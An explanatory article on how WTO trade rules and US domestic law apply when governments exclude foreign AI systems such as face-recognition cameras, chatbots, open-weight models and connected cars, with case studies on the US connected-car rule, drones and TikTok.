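# Trade law and the exclusion of foreign AI systems on safety or values grounds

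## Trade rules and the ways a foreign AI system enters a country

Trade law limits what a government may do to keep foreign products and services out of its market. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now cross borders inside cameras and cars, over the internet, and as files that anyone can download. Some governments want to stop particular systems at the border or remove them from the market afterwards. An exclusion measure is any government act that stops or sharply limits the entry, sale or use of a foreign AI system. Can a state exclude a system it finds dangerous or repugnant without breaking its trade commitments? For most states, the first commitments to consider are those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body through which governments agree trade rules and settle disputes about them. Many states also have duties under regional trade agreements, but the WTO rules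 are the common base.

### Commitments between governments

The WTO began on 1 January 1995, but 23 governments negotiated its core treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in 1947. The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a 1998 booklet that reprints and explains the treaty, describes how the WTO agreements fit together. Alongside the GATT, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those that companies supply online. About a dozen more detailed agreements on goods come under the GATT. The one that matters most for AI is probably the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which governs product rules, standards and conformity tests. Each member also has its own schedules, which list the maximum tariffs it promises on products and the service sectors it opens to foreigners.

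Governments make these promises to one another, so a chatbot company that loses a market cannot bring a WTO case itself. Its government has to decide that the loss is worth a dispute. According to the WTO's introduction to the GATS, opening a service sector does not entail deregulation, and governments keep the right to introduce new rules. Members therefore still have considerable freedom to regulate, but they gave up certain ways of doing so, above all those that single out foreigners.

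### Three basic obligations

The most-favoured-nation rule requires WTO members to treat like products or services from all other members equally. If a state lets in driving software from Japan, it must let in like software from China on the same terms.

National treatment is the duty to treat foreign products or services no worse than like domestic ones. For goods it covers every law that affects sale, purchase, transport, distribution or use, so a state gains nothing by letting a product through customs and then forbidding shops to sell it. There is one gap that matters for AI. The rule does not reach goods that government agencies buy for their own purposes, so a ministry may refuse foreign cameras for its own buildings without breaching it. (Members that signed the separate WTO agreement on government procurement have accepted further duties there.)

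Article XI of the GATT forbids members to use quantitative restrictions, which are bans or quotas on imports or exports, as opposed to tariffs. An import ban is therefore a breach on its face even if it affects only a few units, whereas a steep tariff can be lawful if it stays under the ceiling in the member's schedule.

Trade rules are looser for services than for goods. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, the most-favoured-nation rule applies to nearly all measures affecting services, but national treatment and "market access" (roughly, the services version of the ban on quotas) bind a member only in the sectors it has chosen to list. So two states could ban all foreign chatbots with identical decrees, and only the one that had listed the relevant sector would be in breach.

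Much depends on the word "like" in the two equal-treatment rules. A ban based on the country or company a system comes from conflicts with these rules because an identical system from elsewhere would be allowed in. A ban based on what a system does, or on a test it fails, is more likely to survive if it applies to every maker. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on AI sanctions and WTO law, argues that products that undermine fundamental rights may not be "like" products that don't, because consumers have different habits and preferences regarding them. Some challenges to a ban would then fail at this stage. The argument seems plausible for a camera that sorts people by ethnicity but is much weaker for a popular app. If millions of people happily use a foreign chatbot in place of a domestic one, their government will struggle to show that consumers see the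 two as different products, and that popularity is often part of the reason for wanting the ban.

### How a panel works through a case

If two WTO members fail to settle a dispute in consultations, normally within 60 days, the complaining government may ask for a panel. This is an ad hoc tribunal, usually of three people, that decides the dispute in the first instance. The other government can block the first request, as the United States did to Brazil at a meeting on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a second request succeeds unless every member agrees to refuse it.

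The same rules require the panel to assess the facts, the applicability of the agreements that the parties cite, and whether the measure conforms to them. For an exclusion measure the reasoning runs in this order:

1. Does an agreement apply? The panel works out whether the system is a good, a service or neither, and so which treaty governs it.
2. Is there a breach? The complaining government has to show that the measure violates a duty such as national treatment.
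3. Does an exception excuse the breach? Here the burden moves to the government that adopted the measure. The general exceptions (GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV) excuse breaches made for listed aims such as public morals or health. The security exceptions (GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis*) excuse action that a member considers necessary for its essential security interests.

An import ban on foreign cameras alone fails at step 2 almost by definition. But under a note to the national treatment article, a panel treats a ban that also covers domestic goods as an internal rule, even if customs officers enforce it at the port. The panel then asks only whether foreign goods fare worse under the rule.

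*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* similarly concludes that most AI sanctions would breach one of the basic duties at first sight, so the main question is whether they can be justified. It concludes that sanctions are likely to be lawful if a state genuinely adopts them to protect fundamental rights or national security. For public morals, however, this assumes that the measure is also necessary and is not disguised protectionism. A defending government would probably find these conditions the hardest to prove. Other lawyers were less hopeful about the nearest precedent, Australia's ban on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G phone networks. The chapter cites Zhou and Kong, who called the ban unjustifiable under WTO law, and Voon, who expected Australia to face significant challenges if China complained. No WTO panel has ruled on the ban.

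Until 2019 either side could appeal a panel's legal findings to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, three of whom hear each case. It now has no members, because appointments require consensus and the United States has withheld its consent. Members' terms ran out one after another from June 2017, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, an account by METI, Japan's trade ministry. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, too few to hear an appeal (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). The last seat was empty by December 2020.

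At the November 2026 meeting Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again, complaining that the body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. It has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Because the Appellate Body has no members, a government that loses before a panel can appeal to it and the WTO never adopts the panel's report. Some members have promised one another to use arbitration for appeals instead, and according to the WTO's summary of the meeting, several of them urged others to join. Between governments outside that arrangement, a panel's reading of the rules still carries weight as an argument, but the loser can keep it from becoming binding.

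### Four ways across the border

An import restriction keeps a foreign system away from people on the state's own territory, while an export control keeps the state's own technology from reaching someone abroad. Lawyers often discuss both as sanctions, and Article XI of the GATT covers both, but they address different concerns. In June 2020 the European Parliament called for export controls to deny China, and Hong Kong in particular, technologies that serve to violate basic rights. A month later the US Secretary of State spoke of a possible ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Of the two, only the possible TikTok ban bears on whether a state may exclude a foreign system.

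Foreign AI systems arrive by quite different routes, and the means of stopping them differ accordingly. Four hypothetical systems cover most of the ground.

- Case A is a face-recognition camera whose maker designed it to track an ethnic minority. It is a physical object: it comes in a container, an importer declares it, and a customs officer can turn it away. The offensive part is the software inside, however, and the same camera running other software might offend nobody.
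- Case B is a chatbot that a foreign company serves online. The model stays on servers abroad, and only the user's questions and the answers cross the border. In the terms of the GATS this looks like "mode 1", supply from the territory of one member into the territory of another. Customs officers never see it. The state has to act on whoever it can reach, such as internet providers, app stores, payment companies or the developer's local office if there is one.
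- Case C is an open-weight model with weak safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download and run; weak safeguards mean that it readily helps with requests, say for attack code, that a better-protected model would refuse. After a single download it runs on a local computer with no further link to the developer. There may be no sale, no contract and no importer, and the copy may come from a server in a third country. A state can forbid local firms to host or use the model, but it cannot recall the copies.
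- Case D is a car with foreign driving software. The car goes through customs like any other, but its software may come from a different country than the car does, and the maker can alter it after the sale by sending updates over the air. A test at the port covers only the version in the car that day.

The trade rules predate all four cases. Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, identify automated driving and the blurred line between goods and services as two of the areas where AI most strains the WTO system, and Cases B, C and D each involve one or both. Case A is the closest to the trade that the negotiators had in mind, but many governments would find it the hardest to accept.

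### Safety, values and security

The safety motive for excluding a system is that it may cause harm, even if nobody intends any. Driving software that works well on the roads where its maker trained it may fail elsewhere. Volvo's large-animal detection, for example, did not at first recognise kangaroos, because of the way they jump, and Volvo had to train it on films of them. Cases C and D both raise safety worries. In Case C, a model that gives out dangerous instructions can hurt people who never used it. Safety claims at least lend themselves to testing.

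The values motive is different because the system may work exactly as its maker intended. A camera that tracks an ethnic minority gets more objectionable as it gets more accurate. Societies also differ on what is objectionable. Liu and Lin expect rules based on different local values and public morals to cause trade friction that the drafters of today's treaties did not foresee. One of their examples is the trolley problem, where even groups within one country disagree about whom a runaway vehicle should spare. They want the trading system to defer more to local values and to be wary of strong harmonisation. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* likewise starts from the premise that there is no universal legal or ethical guideline on AI. But more deference to local values also makes it easier to present a commercial preference as a moral one.

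A government with a security motive fears that a rival state may exploit the system, for instance to spy on users or to manipulate an election. The chatbot in Case B might be safe and polite and still send every conversation to a foreign intelligence service. The danger comes from who controls the system, which a laboratory test will often fail to reveal. That is probably why security measures so often ban systems by origin, the kind of ban that is hardest to reconcile with the equal-treatment rules.

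Real measures mix these motives. In 2020 the United States objected to TikTok over "censorship and surveillance". Censorship is mostly a values concern, while surveillance by a foreign state is mostly a security one. Similarly, a foreign car might be unsafe because it brakes too late and also threaten security by sending home footage of military bases. The reason a government gives for a measure affects which exception it invokes, and each exception has its own conditions. The categories can also overlap. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* treats national security as a concern that could fall under public morals.

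Unfair competition is a separate complaint. The same chapter argues that a government subsidises its own AI firms when it feeds them personal data, but governments usually respond to a subsidy with an extra duty on the import, which raises the price and leaves the product on sale. Other governments will still suspect protectionism when a country bans a foreign AI system while its own companies sell a rival one, whichever of the three motives it gives. According to WTO (2026) monitoring, tariffs and other import-restricting measures introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3 percent of world imports at the end of June 2026, the highest share since the monitoring began.

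## Whether an AI system counts as a good or a service

A panel first decides which agreement applies to an AI system, and that decision often settles much of the case. If the system is a good, Article XI of the GATT protects it from import bans, whatever the importing state wrote in its schedule. If it is a service, the complaining government has to find an entry in the importing state's services schedule that covers both the service and the way it is supplied. Without one, the government can rely on little but the most-favoured-nation rule, which a state can satisfy by excluding all foreign suppliers equally.

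A state that wants to ban an AI system will usually call it a service, and the government complaining about the ban will call it a good. WTO members have discussed how their rules apply to electronic commerce since 1998 without settling the question. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, warns in *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* that the question will matter more as manufacturers build AI into more goods.

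### Software inside a product

The camera in Case A and the car in Case D are easier to classify because software inside a product is generally classified with the product. The nearest precedent is a 1997 dispute over magazines, in which Canada argued that its tax on certain foreign-linked editions was really a measure on advertising services. The Appellate Body replied that a magazine's articles and advertisements may have features of services, but together they make up a physical product, so the GATT applied. The same reasoning should cover a camera and its face-recognition software.

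Objecting to the software and not the hardware probably doesn't help the defending state. *China–Publications* (2009) was a dispute over China's controls on foreign books, films and music. China similarly argued that some of its rules regulated content and services, not goods, and it lost on that point too.

A car that contains an AI system is harder to classify after the sale. A state might admit the car but block the updates its maker sends over the air. A complainant could call this a restriction on a good, since national treatment covers laws that affect how people use a product, or a restriction on a service that the maker supplies from abroad. It can plead both, because the Appellate Body accepted in a 1997 case about bananas that one measure can fall under both the goods agreement (GATT) and the services agreement (GATS).

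### A chatbot served from abroad

Case B fits the services treaty fairly well, and the main precedent for it is *US–Gambling*. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state, had online betting companies with American customers. It complained about US laws that prevented these companies from taking bets remotely, including the federal Wire Act, Travel Act and Illegal Gambling Business Act. USTR, the US trade negotiator's office, answered that the United States had never promised to open its gambling market and had imposed no quota.

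The WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2005. The US schedule listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and did not mention gambling. The Appellate Body looked at the classification list and guidelines that negotiators had used to draft their schedules, and concluded that the entry included gambling. So a government can bind itself in a sector without meaning to.

The quota argument was about the wording of GATS Article XVI, the market access rule, which forbids limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" in a listed sector unless the schedule reserves them. The US laws contained no number, but the WTO Appellate Body reasoned that zero is a quantity, just as a promise not to exceed a stated tariff rate still binds when the rate is zero. The panel had explained that the drafters did not need to mention a quota of zero, because a state that wanted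 a total ban would have left the sector out of its schedule. On the American reading, a law stating that "all foreign services are prohibited" would have escaped the rule because it contains no number. The Appellate Body therefore upheld the finding that a ban on one, several or all means of cross-border delivery amounts to a "zero quota". The United States also pleaded public morals, but that defence ultimately failed because of how the United States treated domestic horse-race betting.

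A note from the American Society of International Law argues that the ruling stretched the words "form" and "numerical" to cover rules that only have the effect of a quota. It points out that, under the ruling, a ban on remote gambling is a breach even when it applies to domestic and foreign companies alike. This seems a reasonable reading of the text. Governments may also promise less if opening a sector means losing the power to forbid a way of supplying it. But the ruling remains the leading authority, and a later panel would need a good reason to depart from it.

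A state that has listed the relevant sector in its GATS schedule without reservations breaches its market access commitment if it bans chatbots served from abroad. The complainant doesn't have to show discrimination. By contrast, Irwin and Weiler (2008) observe in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)* that a similar measure on goods would have come under the GATT's national treatment article. So a state that has listed the service and imposes a strict but neutral ban may be better off if the banned system counts as a good.

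Before any exception comes into play, the outcomes look roughly like this:

| The ban covers | The system is a good | It is a service in a fully listed sector | It is a service in an unlisted sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign systems, no domestic ones | Breaches Article XI | Breaches market access and national treatment | No breach |
| Systems from one country | Breaches Article XI and the most-favoured-nation rule | Breaches market access, national treatment and the most-favoured-nation rule | Breaches the most-favoured-nation rule |
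| All systems of one type, domestic ones included | Breach only if foreign goods fare worse, or if the TBT Agreement applies and the ban is needlessly strict | Breaches market access as a zero quota | No breach |
| Any system that fails a safety test | Same as the row above | Unsettled | Usually no breach |

The entry is "unsettled" because the Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantitative measures, which Article XVI covers, and qualitative ones, which it does not. A rule that chatbots must pass a safety test looks more like a qualitative measure. But if no foreign chatbot could pass the test, a complainant would argue that it was in effect a zero quota.

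*US–Gambling* also leaves a defending state some room to restrict foreign AI systems. Antigua could not challenge the "total prohibition" on remote gambling as a measure in its own right, and had to identify particular laws. A government that gets a chatbot removed from app stores through private phone calls therefore leaves a complainant much less to challenge. The panel also found that laws against customers who place bets, as opposed to companies that take them, fall outside the parts of Article XVI at issue. Antigua appealed this finding, but the Appellate Body chose not to rule on it. A state might therefore try to fine its residents for using a foreign chatbot instead of blocking the supplier, although few governments would want to enforce such a law.

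Most schedules date from the 1990s, before chatbots were sold commercially. *China–Publications* is the main authority on how to read such old entries. China had listed "sound recording distribution services". IELP Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) explains that the United States read the entry to cover recorded sound in any form, while China read it to cover only physical media such as CDs. The Appellate Body sided with the United States. It considered the words generic enough for their reach to change over time, whether or not online distribution was technically feasible when China joined the WTO. A state that listed a service in general terms should therefore expect the entry to cover an AI version of it.

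It is less clear which entry covers a chatbot, and no panel has decided the question. At least 77 countries have made commitments on "data processing services", and a language model processes data. But a service is supposed to fall under only one heading, and under the usual classification rules the more specific heading applies. A chatbot marketed as a medical adviser would probably count as a health service, and a state may well have made no commitment on those. For a general-purpose chatbot, the defending state could argue that users are getting tutoring, legal advice or entertainment instead of data processing.

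The entry must also cover mode 1, cross-border supply. Many developing countries have made only limited mode 1 commitments, according to Jose's 2026 report for IISD, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*. So a state may have promised to let a foreign AI company open a local office but not to let it serve customers from abroad.

Governments already raise complaints about apps in the WTO's services bodies. *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (WTO, 2026) records that the Council for Trade in Services reviewed concerns about India's measures on mobile applications at its meetings between 30 November and 4 December.

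### Downloaded weights

The open-weight model in Case C is the contested one. The argument for calling it a good is that the user ends up with a durable file that works without the developer. If the same file arrived on a hard drive, a customs officer would treat the drive as a good, and it seems odd for a trade duty to stop applying because the sender transmitted the file online. India and South Africa have supported a similar idea in the debate over digital tariffs. Jose reports that in 2020 they listed software, films, printed matter, video games, and sound and music among the products that companies once shipped physically and now deliver online.

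AI weights did not replace a product once sold in physical form. Even for music, which people had bought on discs for decades, the Appellate Body treated online distribution as a service in *China–Publications*. The European Union has long held that electronic transmissions can include services under the GATS, and that customs duties do not apply to those services. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that a general "goods" label for generative AI is legally and strategically untenable, and works from the services rules instead. That view seems strongest for a hosted chatbot. A downloaded model is more like packaged software, and a single label for all generative AI may hide the difference.

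The weights may also be neither a good nor a service, since a free download may involve no sale or contract. But the website that hosts the files supplies a service, and so does a cloud company that runs the model for clients. If a state orders internet providers to block the hosting site, the site's home government could complain about the restriction on hosting, however a panel would classify the weights. A law that forbids people to keep or run the file on their own computers is harder to fit into the GATS, partly because it is unclear how the GATS treats measures aimed at consumers.

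Zhang and Shang's *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI products cannot escape existing WTO rules through the gap between goods and services, and that the public morals and security exceptions let states balance trade against other interests. This is probably right, though the paper claims only that current law partly regulates the trade. Even where WTO rules apply, they offer little protection to a chatbot in a service sector that the importing state has not listed in its commitments.

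Jose reports that some WTO members would rather not sort electronic transmissions into goods, services or intellectual property, because they think doing so is complex in practice and gives governments opportunities for protectionism. But the existing agreements attach different duties to these categories, so a panel deciding a real case would have to choose.

### The lapse of the ban on digital tariffs

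For most of the internet's commercial history, governments avoided part of the problem by agreeing not to tax digital imports at the border. In May 1998, WTO ministers declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, a commitment known as the e-commerce moratorium. It needed periodic renewal, usually at the ministerial conferences held about every two years, and it lapsed briefly after the failed conferences of 1999 and 2003. Ministers never defined "electronic transmissions". Some developing countries took the term to mean only the signal, which would leave a state free to tax the film or program the signal carried. Other members, both richer and poorer, took it to include the content as well.

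The latest extension ran out at the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States wanted to renew the moratorium until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey wanted two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames those two countries for blocking a text that 164 members supported. Turkey gave way in May, but Brazil did not. According to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026), Brazil hinted that it might reconsider if others negotiated seriously on agriculture. The moratorium was still lapsed after the WTO's General Council met again in early October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, and members had not revived it by early December.

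Two smaller groups have made their own promises. In May the United States launched a pledge whose signatories agree not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions. Geneva Watch lists 21 members, among them Japan, South Korea and Mexico, and Jose counts 23 by the end of that month. Canada, the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom stayed out. Another 67 members are bringing the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect among themselves. It contains a lasting ban on such duties and rules on matters such as consumer protection and electronic payments. Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, says the agreement needs 45 ratifications to enter into force.

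The legal standing of the e-commerce agreement is disputed because other members have blocked its addition to the WTO's rulebook. India and Pakistan questioned the use of WTO staff and institutions to run it, and the United States told the General Council that it is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives ratifications, while the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

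Outside these groups and various regional and bilateral deals, a state may now put a tariff on a foreign chatbot subscription without breaking any general promise about digital duties. But if it has listed the sector and promised national treatment there, a tariff that falls only on foreign suppliers could breach that promise. Tariffs also suit Case C poorly, because a tariff set as a percentage of price collects nothing on a free download, and officials would have to work out when the import happened and where the product came from.

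The lapse does not affect whether a ban is lawful, because the moratorium covered only duties. It was also a political declaration outside the agreements that panels enforce, so no member could have brought a case for breach of it alone. The GATS applies to a ban on a foreign chatbot today, as it did in 2025. The new pledges not to tax transmissions likewise do not oblige signatories to let them in. Some developing countries feared that a broad moratorium on duties could influence how panels read their services commitments and so widen market access indirectly. India, Turkey and South Africa have voiced such worries about making it permanent.

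### What a customs agency can stop

National customs law has its own categories, which need not match the WTO's. The best-known American case is *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015). ClearCorrect, which made clear plastic aligners for straightening teeth, scanned models of patients' teeth in Texas and sent the data to an affiliate in Pakistan. Staff there planned the tooth movements step by step and sent digital models back over the internet. ClearCorrect then 3D-printed the models in Texas and formed the aligners on them. Align Technology, which makes the rival product Invisalign, complained to the US International Trade Commission (ITC), which can act under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 against the importation of "articles" that infringe American patents. The ITC decided that the digital models were articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them.

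The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned the order by two votes to one. Chief Judge Sharon Prost relied on dictionaries from the period of the statute, which suggested that "articles" meant material things, and on the rest of the law, whose remedies include keeping articles out at the border and seizing them at a port of entry. Neither remedy makes much sense for a transmission. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but Prost found the statute clear and the ITC's reading unreasonable in any case, partly because the ITC had left out the phrase "in the importation of goods" when quoting a 1922 Senate report on unfair competition. Judge Kathleen O'Malley agreed with the result and added that Congress would not have given the ITC power over the internet without saying so.

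Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law broadly to reach new forms of unfair trade, including ones nobody could foresee in 1930. Digital products are now a large part of commerce, and US Customs had itself treated software sent over the internet as imported merchandise. In her view, a patent owner's protection should not depend on whether the infringing file travelled on a disc or through a cable. Her argument about the law's purpose is strong, but it makes it hard to explain why the remedies operate at ports. The full court declined to rehear the case in 2016. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, so the ITC would have even less support from the courts if it tried the same reading again.

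US border officers can therefore enforce an order against the camera in Case A or the car in Case D, including the software inside. They could also stop a hard drive full of model weights. Section 337 doesn't cover the same weights sent as a download, or the chatbot's answers, so anyone facing an exclusion order on the drive could send the file instead. To keep out the systems in Cases B and C, the United States needs laws that act on transactions, companies or networks. The decision interprets one word in one statute, and other import laws, including the ban on goods made with forced labor, have their own wording. It also doesn't bind a WTO panel, so the United States could lose a GATS case over a chatbot that isn't an import under its own customs law.

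Other countries can write their customs law differently. In 2018 Indonesia created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods that arrive electronically. The duty was zero, but Indonesia also required import declarations for these products, which would at least give customs officers a record of what came in. Jose knows of no other WTO member with such a heading, and Indonesia has since promised the United States that it will abolish the heading and suspend the declaration requirement.

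## National laws already used to keep out foreign AI

Governments that have kept out foreign AI have mostly used emergency powers, radio licensing, data-protection law, internet blocking and registration requirements, and have rarely relied on customs law. Many of these measures took effect only after the system had gained millions of users.

### The American rule on connected cars

The clearest import ban on AI software so far is a US rule on cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, published the rule on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it took effect on 17 March.

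The authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in foreign property. President Trump declared one in May 2019, in Executive Order 13873, over information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries". That order lets the Commerce secretary prohibit whole classes of transactions without examining each one. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. That reasoning probably does not invalidate the car rule, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent, or prohibit" imports.

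BIS considered six vehicle systems and settled on two. The vehicle connectivity system is the hardware and software a car uses to communicate by radio above 450 megahertz, including cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The automated driving system is software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places. This covers roughly Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of autonomy and excludes systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. BIS also left out lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use, although it accepted that Chinese lidar poses a security risk. It exempted vehicles over 10,000 pounds and said it would propose a separate rule for them.

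The rule contains three prohibitions:

- Importers may not knowingly bring in connectivity hardware that a company linked to China or Russia designed, developed, manufactured or supplied.
- Carmakers may not knowingly import or sell finished cars containing connectivity or driving software from such a company.
- A carmaker that is itself linked to China or Russia may not sell cars with these systems in the United States, wherever the systems come from. It may not run a robotaxi service there either.

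A company is linked to China or Russia if either country owns or controls it, or if it is subject to either country's jurisdiction or direction. A dominant minority shareholding can be enough, even if the shareholder never uses its power. Employing Chinese citizens is not enough by itself.

The software ban and the ban on linked carmakers apply from model year 2027, and the hardware ban from model year 2030 (or 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year). Software components that existed before 17 March 2026 remain lawful as long as no linked company maintains or alters them afterwards. This exemption helps a carmaker with old Bluetooth code more than one with a Chinese driving system, because driving systems need constant updates.

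Open-source software is exempt if its full human-readable source code is available for anyone to use and modify, unless a company has altered it for proprietary purposes and not shared the changes. An open-weight driving model probably would not qualify, because trained parameters are not human-readable source code.

The stated ground is security. BIS feared that a car could send sensitive data to China or Russia, and that someone there could control it remotely, since both governments can compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services. BIS also argued that driving software is opaque, because a carmaker that buys it usually doesn't know everything it was trained on and cannot find the lines of code that decide how it responds to a given scene. The same is true of American driving software, so this argument supports the ban only when combined with the fear of foreign control.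 One commenter called the threats hypothetical and said Chinese companies had good reason not to provoke a conflict. BIS conceded that many of the risks were forward-looking but wanted to act before anyone exploited them, so there is no driving test that a Chinese system could pass to gain entry.

However, a company can apply for a licence called a "specific authorisation", explaining how it would limit Chinese or Russian influence over the technology. BIS decides each application case by case and does not publish its decisions. Trump's second administration kept the rule, which began to affect carmakers in 2026. Ford applied for an authorisation for its Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Ford develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China. Parts makers had worried about such mixed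 cases from the start, and their trade association asked whether the restrictions would apply "to a single line of code". Pirelli, the Italian tyre company, feared that the rule would affect one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government responded by limiting how many board members that shareholder could appoint.

The United States has treated two Swedish brands under China's Geely group differently. Volvo Cars (2026) announced on 26 May that it had received an authorisation after talks with US officials about its governance, technology and data security. A month later the Commerce Department refused one to Polestar, which must stop selling new models in the United States from model year 2027. The refusal also covers the Polestar 3, which Volvo builds in South Carolina. Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with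 Polestar ban* that Polestar will not appeal. Polestar made only 6 percent of its first-quarter sales in the United States.

According to InsideEVs' *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*, Polestar says Commerce has not explained the refusal, and argues that Volvo is allowed to sell an electric car with identical software. Automotive Fleet notes that Volvo has a larger American business and that Polestar is closer to Geely's corporate structure, which may explain the different treatment. If Polestar is right about the software, the difference must lie in who controls the company or in what it promised. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce treated similar cases the same way.

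Trade law applies differently to each part of the rule. The hardware provision looks like a quantitative restriction under Article XI of the GATT, because it prohibits imports without restricting the same parts made in American factories. The software provision also covers cars assembled in the United States, so Washington could defend it as an internal rule. It would still conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule, because it singles out China and Russia. The robotaxi provision restricts a service, so it comes under the GATS. The United States would need an exception to justify most of the rule, presumably the security exception.

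Congress may soon go further with the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would prohibit the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the ban would last at least 15 years and that Commerce could extend it five years at a time on security grounds. The House is due to vote on the bill in the second week of December 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

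The bill's sponsors openly give commercial reasons for it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars rolling data collection devices, but he also wants to strengthen the American car industry and stop Chinese competitors from undercutting it as they have in Europe. Representative Debbie Dingell cites subsidies, unfair trade practices and slave labour. BIS had based its own rule on security and safety risks. A Chinese complaint against the new law could quote its sponsors as evidence that security was a pretext, or at least that it was only part of the reason.

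### Drones and the radio licence

The December 2025 restriction on drones used a different legal mechanism. Drones contain radios, and nobody may import or market a radio device of this kind in the United States without authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under a 2019 law, the FCC keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it refuses new authorisations for anything on the list. Huawei's network equipment was among the first entries.

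Congress had given security agencies a year to review DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market. If no agency finished a review, the FCC had to list the company's equipment. On 22 December 2025 the FCC went further and listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components. It acted on a finding by security agencies that cited surveillance, data theft and dependence on foreign supply. Modern drones use AI vision software to avoid obstacles and follow people, but the listing doesn't depend on what that software does.

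The listing blocks only new models, so shops may still sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners may keep flying them. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks the response came far too late, because police departments, farmers and power companies already relied on DJI. It draws the same lesson from Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress later had to pay to remove from American networks through a $5 billion programme.

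In January 2026 the FCC gave a one-year exemption to drones that the Pentagon had already vetted and to those with enough American content to meet the "Buy American" standard. The content exemption makes the measure harder to defend under trade law, because a drone's share of American parts is a poor indicator of whether it spies on people. Listing every foreign country avoids singling out China, which helps with the most-favoured-nation rule, but it explicitly treats foreign drones worse than American ones.

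### TikTok and the forced sale

TikTok relies on an AI system that chooses which videos each user sees. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban the app under IEEPA, the same statute that supports the car rule. Federal judges blocked the orders, largely because IEEPA does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials" or personal communications. A video app falls within that exemption much more easily than a car's modem does. A ban on a chatbot under IEEPA would probably face the same objection.

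Congress therefore wrote a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating an app that a foreign adversary controls, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Using such an app is not an offence. The law names TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, and lets the president add others. The ban ends if a sale leaves foreign-adversary holders with less than 20 percent of the app and the president finds that they no longer control it.

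Congress passed the law out of concern that China could collect data on Americans through TikTok and covertly steer what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the data ground, because it thought Congress would have passed it for that reason alone. TikTok shut down for some hours and came back when Trump, about to take office again, promised not to enforce the ban. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement for a year. On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American service, with the cloud company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX holding 15 percent each. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The venture is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, under Oracle's supervision.

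The law excluded the app's owner but let the app stay. The GATS still applies, because it covers any government measure that affects the supply, purchase or use of a service, including rules addressed to app stores. A Chinese complaint would start from the most-favoured-nation rule, since similar apps from Korea or France don't have to be sold. China never brought a complaint, and it has less reason to now that the sale is complete.

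### DeepSeek and European data protection

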